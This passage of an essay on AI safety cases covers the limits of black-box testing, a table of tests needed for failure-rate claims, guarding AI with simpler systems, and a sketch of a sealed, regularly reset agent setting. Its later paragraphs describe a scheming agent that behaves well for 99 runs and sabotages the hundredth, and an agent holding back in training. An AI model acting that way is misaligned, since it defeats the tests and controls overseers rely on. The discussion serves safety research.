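The comparison with aircraft has a weakness. An aircraft engineer can explain why a wing holds, but AI developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. The model may behave differently with a new prompt, and its developer may change it without telling the companies that build on it. Evaluators often lack a correct answer to compare the model's output with, so they argue that the model is no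 worse than the people or software it replaces. Lee and colleagues conclude that the logic of traditional safety cases is not enough on its own for AI. Design decisions can still provide evidence. A developer that removed texts about dangerous pathogens from the training data has a reason to expect that the model doesn't know about them, though it would have to test the model to see whether the removal worked.

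As a remedy, Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates, with set types of claim, argument and evidence, and tools to keep a case up to date as new results arrive. Templates would save time and might help authors avoid forgetting a step. They also make it easier to fill in a form without thinking, which is how the Nimrod's safety case went wrong. Feakins and colleagues raise a related concern about turning arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should fit a particular system and setting. Authors seem less likely to treat a template as a formality if it has the question "How could a capable model fail this test?" instead of a box marked "argument".

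### The limit of testing a black box

All of this assumes that a good enough argument could make test results sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped develop such arguments, doubt this for the most dangerous uses. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they explain that engineers traditionally need a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, and they consider this infeasible for current AI. Evaluators can observe how a model responds to test inputs, but tests don't show them why it responds that way.

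The 3/n rule for runs of failed attempts works equally well for runs of safe behaviour, and it shows how little tests can do alone at 95% confidence:

| Claim about the chance of failure | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| Below 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

The last row is roughly the standard for catastrophic failures in airliners, per hour of flight. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so no manufacturer tests an aircraft that long. Engineers get most of their confidence from understanding the design, and use tests to check that understanding. Without it, an AI developer would have to run all the tests, and the tests would have to resemble real use, including whatever an attacker or a deceptive model might do. An explicit argument would make these requirements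 clear, but it wouldn't supply the evidence needed to meet them.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the AI as little as possible. Simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered to a high standard, should guard it and limit the damage it can do. They accept that this is hard when the guard itself needs AI, for example to recognise other vehicles on a road.

Their objection is strongest for claims that a model will almost never misbehave. A claim that a model lacks an ability can be easier to support, because abilities don't come and go at random as many failures do. If a model can't complete the simplest step of an attack even with training and good tools, and slightly larger models can't either, a few hundred tests may justify a lot of confidence. This advantage disappears as models approach a dangerous level of ability, which the leading models have already reached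 in hacking.

Buhl and colleagues show that lowering the stakes is another way to make modest confidence useful. In their sketch, the agent works in a sealed data centre that the company regularly resets, and sabotaging a research paper takes many bad actions. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the agent behaves badly in at most 1% of them, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The agent would average at most 10 bad actions per run, and if these were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be less than one in a million. Supporting the 1% figure takes only about 300 clean tests.

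But a scheming agent's bad actions would not be independent. An agent that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and sabotaged every action in the hundredth would also have an error rate of 1%. To rule that out by testing, the company would have to show that such runs are extremely rare, which would again take millions of tests. Buhl and colleagues plan to deal with deliberate misbehaviour partly by training the agent throughout its use and partly by getting evidence that it isn't holding back in training. They don't yet know how to get that evidence and strongly expect it to require new ways of looking inside the model.

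They still think such cases are worth writing. Combining an argument from training with tests of behaviour and studies of the model's internals might produce a decent case despite flaws in each part. Writing the sketch also clarified their thinking, and the sketch became the basis for the alignment part of the institute's research agenda. Bloomfield and Rushby's objection counts against a company that would use the same argument, with the same gaps, to release a model that could do serious harm, but not against using it to plan research, since researchers need to know where evidence is missing.
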